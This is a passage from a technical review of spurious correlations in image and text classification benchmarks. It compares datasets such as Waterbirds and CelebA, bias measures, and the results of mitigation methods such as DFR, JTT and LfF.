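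The first term is the evidence from the core features, which they assume stays the same between training and testing. The second is the effect of the attribute, which equals 1 and drops out if the attribute is unrelated to the label. The third is the base rate of the label. A classifier can therefore go wrong after training because the second term, the third, or both have changed. The table below applies their four types to the invented cutlery photographs and lists the datasets in which they find each type.

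| Type of shift | Example in the training photographs | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Most spoons lie on blue and most forks on white | Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, CXRMultisite |
| Attribute imbalance | 90% of the spoons and 90% of the forks lie on blue | Waterbirds, MultiNLI, CivilComments, NICO++, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, CXRMultisite |
| Class imbalance | There are 900 spoons and 100 forks | Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, NICO++, MIMICNotes, CheXpert, CXRMultisite |
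| Unseen attributes | No fork lies on blue, but some do in the test | NICO++, ImageNetBG, Living17 |

MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are collections of chest X-rays, and MIMICNotes consists of clinical notes. ImageNetBG tests whether a network still recognises objects with swapped backgrounds, and Living17 tests a network on kinds of animals missing from its training data.

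Waterbirds has three of the four problems: the intended correlation, a shortage of waterbirds and, as a result, a shortage of water backgrounds. A method that improves the score on Waterbirds may be correcting any of these. CelebA has the correlation and a shortage of blond people, but its genders are fairly balanced. MetaShift comes closest to isolating the correlation, since its labels and attributes are both split almost evenly.

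Yang and colleagues mark CivilComments for the two imbalances but not for spurious correlation, although researchers often use it to test methods against such correlations. The training counts support their choice. In the coarse version, 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest, and the magnitudes are only 0.010 and 0.007. A classifier could perform badly on toxic comments simply because they make up only 11% of the data.

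Their classification of MultiNLI is more debatable. They mark it only for attribute imbalance because negation words are rare, but they also describe negation as highly correlated with contradiction. Both descriptions are right. Which one matters depends on whether a network's errors are concentrated in examples that contain negation words but are not contradictions.

Yang and colleagues found that existing methods helped with spurious correlation and class imbalance but hardly at all with the other two. They also note that their measures cover only the attribute and the label. Even a perfect correlation does no harm if the network cannot detect the attribute in the input. They expect most attributes in these datasets to be easy to detect, but they did not measure this.

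*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a network to tell whether an example comes from the training set or the test set, given the input and its label. It then uses the network's learned features to estimate two quantities, each between 0 and 1. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two sets, much like unseen attributes. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both sets but go with different labels. This method needs no group labels and can detect cues that nobody has annotated.

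Ye and colleagues estimate a correlation shift of 0.55 for Colored MNIST, 0.29 for CelebA and 0.24 for NICO, a collection of images of objects in varied contexts. The CelebA figure is for a version they rebuilt from a subset of the faces to imitate Colored MNIST, not for the original dataset, so this order does not confirm that constructed correlations are stronger than natural ones.

Correlation shift also measures a change between two datasets, not the strength of a correlation in one. If the training and test sets had the same correlation, the shift would be zero, however strong the correlation was. The figure for Colored MNIST is high partly because the colours are reversed in the test set. Ye and colleagues also found some correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, two collections of natural images that look almost the same to people, so such a shift can occur without anyone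 designing it.

### Are the constructed correlations unrealistic?

Kuang and colleagues rely mainly on COCO and COMPAS, and neither figure supports their case as much as it seems to. In the COCO figure of 0.08, the biased value must be the presence of a skateboard, because neither gender is as rare as 8%. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, found about one woman for every three men in COCO. The dataset has 80 object categories, and most photographs will lack any given one, so choosing a single object as the cue makes low prevalence likely.

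A network that guesses gender from the surroundings can use all the objects. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) examined the 66 types of object that occur often enough with people. They found that 86.6% of these types appeared more often with men than with women, and 37.9% appeared with men in at least 70% of cases. If ten such objects each appeared in 8% of the photographs, independently of one another, 57% of the photographs would contain at least one. The cues together could therefore be far more prevalent than the skateboard.

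These percentages don't translate directly into bias magnitudes, because they compare men with women and not with the base rate. If men make up 75% of the people, an object that appears with men 75% of the time gives no information about gender. Tang and colleagues report that 90% of the surfboard images show only men. Against a base rate of 75%, that gives a magnitude of about 0.09, just below the threshold. The average object in their count appears with men 65% of the time, so relative to the same base rate it is slightly associated with women.

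The gender labels are also imperfect. Tang and colleagues inferred them from the captions and kept only images that each showed one person. Human checkers agreed with 92% of the labels for women and 95% of those for men.

Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked analysis of the COMPAS data, counts 3,175 African-Americans (51%) and 2,103 Caucasians (34%) among 6,172 people. If Kuang and colleagues used similar data, neither group can have passed the threshold, because either one would have raised the COMPAS prevalence well above the reported 0.15. All the other groups together make up 14.5%, which is close to that figure.

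At a threshold of 0.1, African-Americans apparently do not count as a biased value, even though COMPAS is known for its bias against them. This can happen because they make up half the data, which pulls the overall base rate towards their own. A difference that is small by this measure may still be serious for the people it affects.

Kuang and colleagues also provide a counterexample in an appendix, where they plot CelebA with heavy make-up as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. They acknowledge that the result resembles the constructed benchmarks, with most examples in two of the four groups. These are the same natural photographs in which gender and blond hair give a prevalence of 0.42. The make-up and gender pair could be used to argue that natural correlations are widespread.

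The choice of datasets could bias the comparison in either direction. Researchers study COCO and COMPAS because they are known to be biased, so an attribute picked at random would probably have an even weaker relation to the label. But several of the natural examples come from fairness research, where the attribute is often race, gender or age, and cues such as a hospital's metal tokens may behave differently. To find out what is typical, a study would have to sample tasks and cues without first looking for bias, and none of these does.

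The evidence does justify a narrower criticism of Waterbirds. Its correlation is unusually strong and covers every image, so testing a method only on Waterbirds does not show how it handles examples without a predictive cue. This gap matters for methods like LfF and JTT, which use the errors of a first network to find the minority groups. If most examples have no strong cue, that network is more likely to learn the core feature, and its errors are less informative about the cue.

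A weak correlation in the data can still affect a model's output. Tang and colleagues built a balanced test set from COCO, with 500 images of men, 500 of women, and nearly equal numbers of each alongside every type of object. Captioning models named the wrong gender in 12.1% of these images on average, compared with 7.7% in the original test set. Part of the increase comes from the larger share of women, because the models misidentified women more often than men (16.7% against 7.7%). With three men for every woman, the same error rates would give about 10%, so roughly half of the increase could be due to the change in surroundings.

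Models can also exaggerate a correlation. Zhao and colleagues trained one on imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with activities and the people performing them. The cook was a woman in 67% of the training images of cooking, but in 84% of the model's predictions on new images.

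## Experiments that change the correlation

Mutual information and prevalence depend only on the labels, but the harm a correlation does also depends on the classifier. With constructed images, researchers can change one property at a time, such as how visible the background is, and retrain the network to see the effect.

### Measuring the harm with K

Bell and colleagues propose a measure called K that takes the network into account. They train the same network twice, once with ERM and once with reweighting by group. They then compare the probabilities that the two versions give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

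K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ERM model) ]

Suppose spoons on white are the worst group in the cutlery example. If the ERM model typically gives "spoon" a probability of 0.2 for these photographs and the reweighted model gives it 0.8, then K is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. K is zero if reweighting makes no difference to the worst group, and negative if it makes the predictions there worse. The published values are presumably averages per example, because they are so small.

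Bell and colleagues expect three factors to matter: how often the cue and the label go together, how easily the network can learn the cue, and how hard the core task is. To check that K responds to all three, they altered Waterbirds and CelebA. For Waterbirds, they reran the script that pastes the birds onto backgrounds and set a different correlation each time. For CelebA, they chose different subsets of the photographs while keeping the total number the same.

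| Change | Dataset | Effect on K |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger correlation | Waterbirds and CelebA | Rises |
| More noise in the background | Waterbirds | Falls, unless there was no correlation to begin with |
| Plain grey background | Waterbirds | Falls about as far as with pure noise |
| More noise over the bird | Waterbirds | Rises |
| More errors in the background labels | Waterbirds | Becomes less able to detect the correlation |

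The two noise experiments leave every label unchanged, so mutual information stays the same while K changes. Noise in the background makes the cue harder to use, and noise over the bird makes the core task harder, although the bird's outline remains visible. The grey background is a useful control because a network can memorize random noise, but plain grey contains nothing to memorize.

Bell and colleagues also built two new datasets with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds shows the same birds on urban and rural backgrounds and has the same K as Waterbirds, 1.32. Animals vs. Plants consists of natural photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the spurious attribute. A simple classifier identified the continent no better than chance, and K is only 0.22. This comparison isolates the effect of the spurious attribute less well than the noise experiments do, because the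 core task changes too, but it shows that a strong statistical correlation can be nearly harmless.

Reweighting by group corrects for rare classes as well as for the spurious correlation, so class imbalance alone could in principle produce a high K. Animals vs. Plants has the same class imbalance as Waterbirds but a much lower K, so imbalance probably explains little of the Waterbirds value. K is fairly stable across training choices. Replacing reweighting with Group DRO gave almost the same values (a correlation of 0.97), and other learning rates and batch sizes gave correlations above 0.9.

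### Why CelebA has a higher K than Waterbirds

K is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, although the correlation, measured by mutual information, is much weaker in CelebA. If the logarithms are natural, the probability that the reweighted model assigns to the correct label in the worst group is typically about 11 times the ERM model's for CelebA and about 4 times for Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their three factors may explain it.

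The correlation is about equally strong in the two datasets for the examples that K measures. In the training data, 1.6% of the birds on land are waterbirds, and 2.0% of the men are blond. Relying on the cue is therefore about as misleading for blond men as for waterbirds on land. Mutual information is much lower for CelebA because it also averages over the women, for whom gender is a weak predictor of hair colour.

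That leaves how easy the cue is to learn and how hard the core task is. Many parts of a face indicate gender, so a network can probably learn it easily. There is no sharp boundary between blond and light brown hair, so the network may often rely on gender instead. A gull and a woodpecker are easier to tell apart, even on the wrong background.

This explanation is plausible but untested, and at least one other is possible. K depends on probabilities, so it counts a confident mistake more heavily than a less confident one. If an ERM model gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, K rises by 2.3, although the prediction is wrong in both cases. CelebA has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, and a network trained on it may make its mistakes more confidently.

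On Waterbirds, adding noise to the bird or the background could distinguish between these explanations. The equivalent experiment on CelebA would have to remove the signs of gender from a face without changing the hair. Image-editing software might nearly do this, but the result would be a constructed benchmark.

### Weaker and rarer cues in Colored MNIST

Kuang and colleagues used the same kind of control to test their claim that the usual benchmarks overstate how well some mitigation methods work. They made several versions of Colored MNIST with ten digits on ten background colours. In the usual design, each colour goes with one digit 98% of the time. In a second version, it does so only 50% of the time, and in a third, only one colour is tied to a digit. They did the same with Corrupted CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, where the cue is a type of image damage,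 such as blur.

The table shows accuracy on test images that break the correlation. For the unbiased version, which has no correlation to break, it shows average accuracy.

| Cue in training | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, LfF | Corrupted CIFAR10, ERM | Corrupted CIFAR10, LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten values, each 98% predictive | 48.5% | 65.6% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Ten values, each 50% predictive | 91.1% | 68.4% | 62.5% | 55.0% |
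| One value, 98% predictive | 85.2% | 58.0% | 55.9% | 47.7% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 67.9% | 52.0% |

LfF beats ERM in the usual design and loses in all the others. Three related methods follow the same pattern on both datasets. On Colored MNIST, the order reverses mainly because ERM improves so much when the cue is weaker or rarer. LfF's accuracy stays between 58% and 70%, and is only 70% even when there is no bias. The method itself seems to lower accuracy substantially, so it helps only when ordinary training fails badly.

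Kuang and colleagues trace this problem to LfF's biased network. When an image has no strong cue, this network has to learn the digit itself, and it then classifies the image easily. LfF therefore gives the image little weight when training the main network, even though such images are among the best for learning what digits look like. The weights they recorded during training fit this explanation.

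They also tested whether the biased network was the problem by shuffling patches of each image before feeding it to that network, which destroyed the digit's shape but kept its colour. LfF's accuracy rose to 91.0% with the weak cue and 90.5% with the single strong colour, but only to 66.9% in the usual design. Since they left the main network's training procedure unchanged, this is strong evidence that the biased network was the problem. On Corrupted CIFAR10, the same change added about seven points in each of the two new designs, which brought LfF roughly level with ERM.

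The size of LfF's losses is less certain than the explanation. Kuang and colleagues ran each method three times with the default settings from its original paper, and settings chosen for strongly biased data may work poorly on weakly biased data. Better tuning might recover some of the 24 points that LfF loses to ERM on unbiased digits.

Their new designs are also less like COCO and COMPAS than the name "low prevalence" suggests. By their formula, a colour that goes with its digit half the time has a magnitude of 0.37, close to the 0.43 for land backgrounds in Waterbirds. In the version with one strong colour, each of the other nine has a magnitude of about 0.29 if all colours are equally common, because the digit tied to the strong colour hardly ever appears in the others. The prevalence would be 1 in both designs at the threshold of 0.1 that they applied to COCO and COMPAS. The experiment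 shows that LfF's advantage disappears as the cue weakens, but it doesn't reproduce the COCO and COMPAS distributions that motivated it.

Their results on natural data only partly fit the argument. JTT, which also relies on the mistakes of a first model, had a worst-group score 3 points below ERM's on MultiNLI, but 9 points above on CivilComments and 28 above on CelebA. CivilComments has the weakest correlation of the three, so low prevalence alone does not predict when such methods fail. JTT may help there by giving more weight to toxic comments, which are rare.

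The clearest evidence for this argument for more realistic benchmarks comes from an artificial one, coloured digits, and the argument would be hard to make without it. Strengthening a weak correlation in COCO would require changing which photographs are in the dataset, and then any change in LfF's accuracy could have several causes.

### A mechanism from a toy model

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used an even simpler construction, made from random numbers, to explain a pattern they had found in images. They studied overparameterized models, which have enough parameters to fit every training example perfectly. Such models usually have lower average error than smaller ones. But when Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the training by group, error in the worst group rose as the models got larger.

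| Data | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, overparameterized models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | More than 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | At least 42.4% |
| Toy data | 28.5% | About 55% |

The experiments varied the width of a neural network for CelebA and the number of random features computed from a fixed, pretrained network for Waterbirds. With plain ERM, worst-group error was high at every model size.

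In the toy data, the label and the spurious attribute are each +1 or −1, and they agree in 90% of the 3,000 training examples. Each example consists of 200 numbers. The 100 core numbers equal the label plus random noise with a variance of 100, and the 100 spurious numbers equal the attribute plus noise with a variance of 1. Averaging the core numbers leaves noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a rule based on them alone would be wrong about 16% of the time. The attribute can be recovered almost perfectly from the spurious numbers, which are much less noisy.

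A large model can fit all the training data in more than one way. It can use the spurious numbers and memorize the 300 examples in which the attribute is misleading, or use the core numbers and memorize the roughly 480 examples it would otherwise misclassify. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training tends towards solutions that memorize fewer examples, which here means using the spurious numbers. A small model cannot memorize many examples, and reweighting increases the penalty for mistakes in the minority groups, so the model does better by using the core numbers.

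The toy data let them test this account by changing one thing at a time. When they replaced the spurious numbers with noise centred on zero, large models had the lowest worst-group error. The same happened when they made the groups equal in size, so that following the attribute would have meant memorizing half the data. When they varied how informative the spurious numbers were, small models did better than large ones only if the spurious numbers were at least as informative as the core ones.

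They confirmed the pattern on the photographs but could not isolate its cause as cleanly. Errors were highest in the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though the large models fitted those groups perfectly in training. They acknowledge that real groups can also differ in other ways, for example in how many of their labels are wrong.

The account also predicts that if large models rely on the cue because it reduces how much they must memorize, discarding examples from the majority groups should help them more than giving extra weight to the minority. Sagawa and colleagues found that it does, and that a large model trained on less than 5% of the data performed about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and in the worst group. This is one of the better examples of a mechanism that carries over from constructed to natural data, although the error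 rates do not.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), a later theoretical paper on ordinary training without reweighting, proves a trade-off between reliance on the cue and test loss. This trade-off implies that using a spurious correlation can improve predictions when the test data also contain it, so a model that relies on the cue is not necessarily overfitting.

### Few exceptions or none

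The strength of a correlation depends on how many examples break it. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) varied that number on six image datasets. They kept all the examples that followed the correlation and added N examples in which the attribute and the label were unrelated. They always tested on uncorrelated data.

In four of the datasets, the makers controlled factors such as the colours of simple shapes or the lighting on toys. The other two are less controlled. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue from five hospitals, and Wiles and colleagues arranged the training data so that, apart from the N exceptions, tumours came from two hospitals and healthy tissue from the other three. iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and they paired each animal with the location where it appeared most often.

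"A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" compared 19 methods and trained more than 85,000 models across all its experiments. Under spurious correlation, the most consistent method was to train an image generator to change the attribute and keep everything else the same, for example by turning a red heart blue, and to use its output as training data. Pretraining on ImageNet also generally helped, but not on Camelyon17. JTT did not consistently beat the baseline, which already sampled rare combinations more often.

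No method was best in every case. Randomly changing the colours of training images was essential on two of the datasets of coloured objects but harmful on Camelyon17, perhaps because colour carries real information in stained tissue. Model selection may also have affected the ranking of methods, because Wiles and colleagues chose models by their accuracy on validation data with the same correlation as the training data, which favours models that rely on that correlation.

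They never set N to zero, because the training data would then no longer determine the task. If every spoon lay on blue and every fork on white, the labels could just as well mean "blue" and "white" as "spoon" and "fork". A learner would need other information to identify the intended meaning.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested this extreme case on Waterbirds with CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models that learned to match images with captions. They trained on the usual version, which has a 95% correlation, and on one with 100%, and used the same balanced test images for both.

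| Worst-group accuracy | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on Waterbirds | 51.3% | 51.3% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| New last layer, trained with ERM | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Pretraining on the same composites with ordinary labels | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| Background-invariant pretraining | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

Removing the last 5% of exceptions lowered the ordinary classifiers' scores by 37 and 46 points. With a perfect correlation, training on Waterbirds gave worse results than skipping that training and using the model to choose the caption that fitted the image better. DFR is missing from the comparison at 100% correlation because it needs minority examples to fit its last layer.

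Zaazou and Thomas's method performs almost equally well on the two versions. They paste each bird onto many random backgrounds and average the model's internal representations of these composites, so that the effects of the backgrounds largely cancel out. They then train the model to give every composite of that bird the averaged representation. This supplies the missing information from outside the benchmark, since a random background cannot predict the label. A model trained on the same composites with ordinary labels did much better than the standard classifiers but still lost more than 11 points at 100% correlation, so the additional images account for much of the gain but not all of it.

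The method also works only if the cue can be separated from the object. Zaazou and Thomas say that it would not work on CelebA, where the spurious attribute is part of the face. A result at 100% correlation on Waterbirds therefore applies to backgrounds, and perhaps to other separable cues, but not to spurious correlations in general.

Retraining on data without the correlation may not help if the network never learned the feature it now needs. *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on images that each joined a digit and a photograph, which always matched in training. The network was then frozen, and a new last layer was fitted on images in which digit and photograph were unrelated. With a network trained on labels, the new layer identified the photograph only 51.5% of the time, where guessing would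 give 50%. With networks trained without labels, the average was 80% or 86%, depending on the type of training.

DFR assumes that the network has already learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this held for Waterbirds even when background and bird always matched. It did not hold here, possibly because the digits are so much easier to learn than the photographs that the network could fit the training data from the digits alone.

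### Changing correlations in natural data

An effect measured on Waterbirds may differ in size on other data, so several researchers have tried to set the correlation in natural data by choosing which examples to include.

Shi and colleagues varied the correlation in Camelyon17 and in FMoW, a collection of satellite images, by discarding examples until the label correlated with the image's source to a chosen degree. Under strong correlations, learning without labels gave better results than learning with them on these real images, as it had on their constructed datasets.

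Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) tested much weaker correlations in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*. They added a small coloured square to each training image and varied the share of each class with the matching colour from 52% to 80%, where 50% would mean no correlation. On test images with the colours reassigned, performance fell steadily as the share rose, with no sign of a level below which the network ignored the squares. Performance hardly changed when the test images had no squares, or squares in new colours. The networks had also learned the core features, but used the squares when they were present.

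To repeat this with natural cues, Bissoto and colleagues used earlier results on skin lesion photographs, which often contain rulers, hair, ink marks or dark corners. Researchers had divided the photographs between training and test sets so that these artefacts went with different diagnoses in each, without adding anything to the images. They varied the strength of the correlation by moving gradually from a random division to the most biased one. Performance again fell with fairly weak biases. But each division also puts different photographs in the training and test sets, so some of the change in performance could come from the images themselves. Bissoto and colleagues give this uncertainty as a reason for also using the coloured squares.

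In CelebA, this kind of control can require discarding much of the data. Suppose a builder wanted 95% of blond people to be women and 95% of everyone else to be men, to match the correlation with backgrounds in Waterbirds. Blond people are already 94% female, so that class would need little change, but the builder would have to discard about 68,000 of the 71,629 women who are not blond, or 42% of the whole training set. To remove the correlation without changing the overall shares of women and blond people, the builder could keep only about 22,000 of the 162,770 images, because there are so few blond men. In Waterbirds, the builder could remove the correlation by pasting the birds onto different backgrounds, which would keep the number of images at 4,795.

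Choosing a subset also controls only one of the three factors that Bell and colleagues identify. It can make gender a better or worse predictor of blond hair, but it cannot directly make gender harder to see or hair colour easier to judge. If CelebA's high K comes from how easy gender is to see and how hard hair colour is to judge in the photographs, as seems likely, changing the correlation alone will not explain it.

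## Mitigation methods tested side by side

*An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) compares seven mitigation methods with ordinary training (ERM) on one constructed dataset and two natural ones. Some methods ranked very differently from one dataset to another, but whether the data was constructed or natural does not seem to be the main reason.

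### One cue or seven

Shrestha and colleagues built a dataset called Biased MNIST because Colored MNIST has only one misleading cue. Each image is a grid of three by three cells with the digit in one of them. Seven properties of the image correlate with the digit:

- the background colour
- the colour of the digit
- the position of the digit in the grid
- the shapes in the other cells
- the colour of those shapes
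- the type of texture
- the colour of the texture

Each cue has ten possible values. In training, it takes the value that goes with the digit 70% of the time and one of the other nine values the rest of the time. In the test set, the cues are unrelated to the digit.

The natural datasets are CelebA, with the usual blond-hair task, and GQA, a set of questions about photographs. GQA has many cues, such as which objects often appear together and which answers are common for each kind of question.

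Five of the seven methods need labels for the cue: reweighting by group, Group DRO, IRM, RUBi and Learning Not to Learn. RUBi trains an extra branch to predict the answer from the cue alone and gives more weight to examples where that branch fails. Learning Not to Learn penalizes the network if the cue can be predicted from its features. The other two methods, LfF and spectral decoupling, need no cue labels. Spectral decoupling penalizes large outputs to reduce the network's reliance on a single dominant feature.

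| Method | Uses cue labels | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2% | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| Learning Not to Learn | Yes | 79.2% | 40.6% | 28.6% |
| IRM | Yes | 79.8% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| LfF | No | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

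Results on Biased MNIST, a constructed dataset, are a poor guide to results on CelebA but a better guide to those on GQA, though both are natural datasets. Group DRO is almost the best method on CelebA but the worst on Biased MNIST, and LfF goes from worst to best. On GQA, Group DRO does as badly as it does on Biased MNIST. All five methods that use cue labels lose to ERM on both GQA and Biased MNIST, and both datasets have a large number of cues.

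In the main comparison on Biased MNIST, each run of these five methods used labels for only one of the seven cues, and the table shows the average over the seven choices. Reweighting, Group DRO and RUBi reduced reliance on the labelled cue, but the trained models still relied heavily on the other six.

All five methods still performed worse than ERM with labels for all seven cues, and Group DRO, RUBi and IRM got worse as the number of labelled cues rose. Seven cues with ten values each can combine in ten million ways for every digit, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Most groups are therefore empty, and a method that optimizes for the worst group may end up optimizing for a handful of unusual images.

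The results on GQA also depend on how the groups are defined. Group DRO's 26.4% is an average over four definitions. With two groups, one for common answers and one for rare answers, it scored 46.9%, slightly better than ERM. It scored 10.8% with 115 groups, 28.6% with 1,833 and 19.4% with 133,328. So Group DRO can help on this natural dataset too, if someone can describe the problem with a few large groups.

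LfF succeeded on Biased MNIST but did badly on the version of Colored MNIST in which each colour predicted the digit only half the time. One explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that the cues in Biased MNIST are very strong together, though each is only somewhat stronger than colour was in Colored MNIST. If the cues vary independently, a rule that picks the digit favoured by the most cues would be right about 98% of the time in training. LfF needs a biased network that doesn't learn the digit's shape, and here that network can do well on nearly every image using the cues alone. On CelebA, gender is a poor predictor of women's hair colour, so the biased network has to learn something about hair.

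The comparison also has several confounds. Shrestha and colleagues used a small convolutional network for Biased MNIST, a larger standard one (ResNet-18) for CelebA and a third design for GQA. They averaged three runs on Biased MNIST but ran each method once on the other two datasets.

The choice of network can affect which cues a model uses. The small network hardly used the digit's position, with a gap of 2.2 to 8.7 points between images that followed this cue and images that broke it. Adding layers that give the network access to coordinates increased the gap to between 11.1 and 25.6 points.

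The scores are also averages over groups (on GQA, over common and rare answers), so they can hide very low accuracy in one group. A model with 96% accuracy in three of CelebA's groups and 33% in the fourth would average about 80%, like ERM in the table. Group DRO and the other methods that improved accuracy on blond people in CelebA lost accuracy on everyone else, which suggests that part of their gain came from answering "blond" more often.

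### Why DFR gains most on Waterbirds

Yang and colleagues ran a larger comparison that reports worst-group accuracy. In its hardest setting, methods get no attribute labels in the training or validation data, so those designed to balance groups balance classes instead. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, picked the one with the highest worst-class accuracy and repeated the training with three random seeds.

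The table shows the mean and standard deviation over those seeds. CRT (classifier retraining) is similar to DFR, but fits its new last layer to class-balanced training data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 63.2 ± 1.2 |
| DFR | 89.0 ± 0.2 | 73.7 ± 0.8 | 64.4 ± 0.1 |
| CRT | 76.3 ± 0.8 | 69.6 ± 0.7 | 67.8 ± 0.3 |
| Resampling | 70.0 ± 1.0 | 74.1 ± 2.2 | 61.0 ± 0.6 |
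| JTT | 71.2 ± 0.5 | 48.3 ± 1.5 | 51.0 ± 4.2 |
| LfF | 75.0 ± 0.7 | 53.0 ± 4.3 | 42.2 ± 7.2 |

The full results compare 16 methods with ERM. All 16 beat it on Waterbirds, 12 on CelebA and only seven on CivilComments. A gain on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method will help elsewhere. Seven of the 16 gains on Waterbirds are also smaller than the standard deviation of ERM's own score.

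DFR gains 20 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and one on CivilComments. To find out why such methods work, Yang and colleagues split the network into its features and its last layer, and trained each part either normally or on balanced data. For each type of shift, they averaged the results over the datasets where it was dominant. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy from ERM, in points.

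| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

DFR changes only the last layer, so based on these results it should help on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have both a spurious correlation and a rare class. It should help little on CivilComments if the main problem in that dataset is attribute imbalance. But that explanation is incomplete, because toxic comments are also rare, and CRT gains almost five points on CivilComments by retraining the same layer.

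Some of the 8.1-point gain in the spurious correlation column may also come from correcting class imbalance. In this setting, "balanced" means balanced by class, which can directly fix the problem of a rare class. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with a spurious correlation but nearly equal classes, DFR scored 81.4% and ERM 82.1%.

DFR and CRT both balance the classes, so class balancing cannot explain DFR's 13-point lead on Waterbirds. A more likely reason is that DFR normally fits its last layer to validation data, which in Waterbirds are balanced by background. The new layer therefore learns from images without the correlation, even if nobody labels the backgrounds. CelebA's validation set is skewed like its training set, with 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women. On CelebA, DFR leads CRT by only four points, and simple resampling does as well as DFR.

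A more recent experiment supports this explanation. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduce POTER, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble a chosen set of validation examples. On Waterbirds, it scored 90.9% when they used group labels to choose that set and 89.3% when they used the whole validation set without group labels. They say the second result probably benefits from the balanced validation set. The gain from DFR or POTER will probably be smaller on a new dataset without group labels, because the validation data will usually be skewed.

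The underlying idea, that ordinary networks learn useful core features but weight them badly, does carry over to natural data. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks with ERM, reweighting and Group DRO, then fitted a new last layer for each on group-balanced validation data. On Waterbirds, this raised ERM from 68.8% to 91.1%, while Group DRO went from 90.6% to 90%. Group DRO's original advantage must therefore have come mostly from its last layer.

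The test was repeated on five natural datasets: CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments, satellite images and chest X-rays. The X-ray task is to detect a collapsed lung, but most patients who have one already have a chest drain, which is an easy cue. After both had a new last layer, no robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points on any dataset.

With a stronger network, ERM followed by DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA, but only 50% on the satellite images. In the satellite dataset, the groups are regions of the world and the test images are more recent than the training images, so a new last layer has to correct for more than a spurious correlation.

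### How model selection changes the result

JTT shows how much a comparison can depend on details other than the method and the dataset. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA is below ERM's in one study and far above it in two others:

| Source of the CelebA scores | ERM | JTT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 57.6% | 48.3% | −9.3 |
| Kuang and colleagues | 45.6% | 73.1% | +27.6 |
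| Jo and colleagues | 47.7% | 81.5% | +33.8 |

Jo and colleagues took most of their baseline scores from the original papers, and "Just Train Twice" (JTT) used group labels in the validation set to choose its settings. Yang and colleagues chose settings using only class labels. This difference probably matters, because JTT's score on Waterbirds fell by 24 points when its settings were selected by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy.

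It may not be the only cause. ERM's score varies by 12 points between these studies, so the training differed too. Kuang and colleagues also describe a CelebA task with heavy make-up as the label, although their ERM scores (95.8% on average and 45.6% in the worst group) look similar to the usual ones for blond hair. Their JTT model improved worst-group accuracy, but its average accuracy fell to 80.5%.

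Class labels are a poor guide for choosing between models on CelebA because men make up only 6% of the blond people in the validation set. Suppose two models are equally accurate on blond women, but one is 40% accurate on blond men and the other 80%. Their accuracy on the blond class would differ by only 2.4 points. A small difference in accuracy on blond women could easily outweigh that.

On Waterbirds, the same 40-point improvement for waterbirds on land would raise accuracy on the waterbird class by 20 points, because the benchmark's builders put half of the validation set's waterbirds on land. Model selection without group labels is therefore much easier on this constructed benchmark.

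Yang and colleagues measured how many points of worst-group accuracy different selection rules lost compared with the best possible stopping point. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the loss for each rule.

| Selection rule | CelebA | CivilComments | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 ± 6.3 | 3.2 ± 5.2 | 1.5 ± 3.0 |
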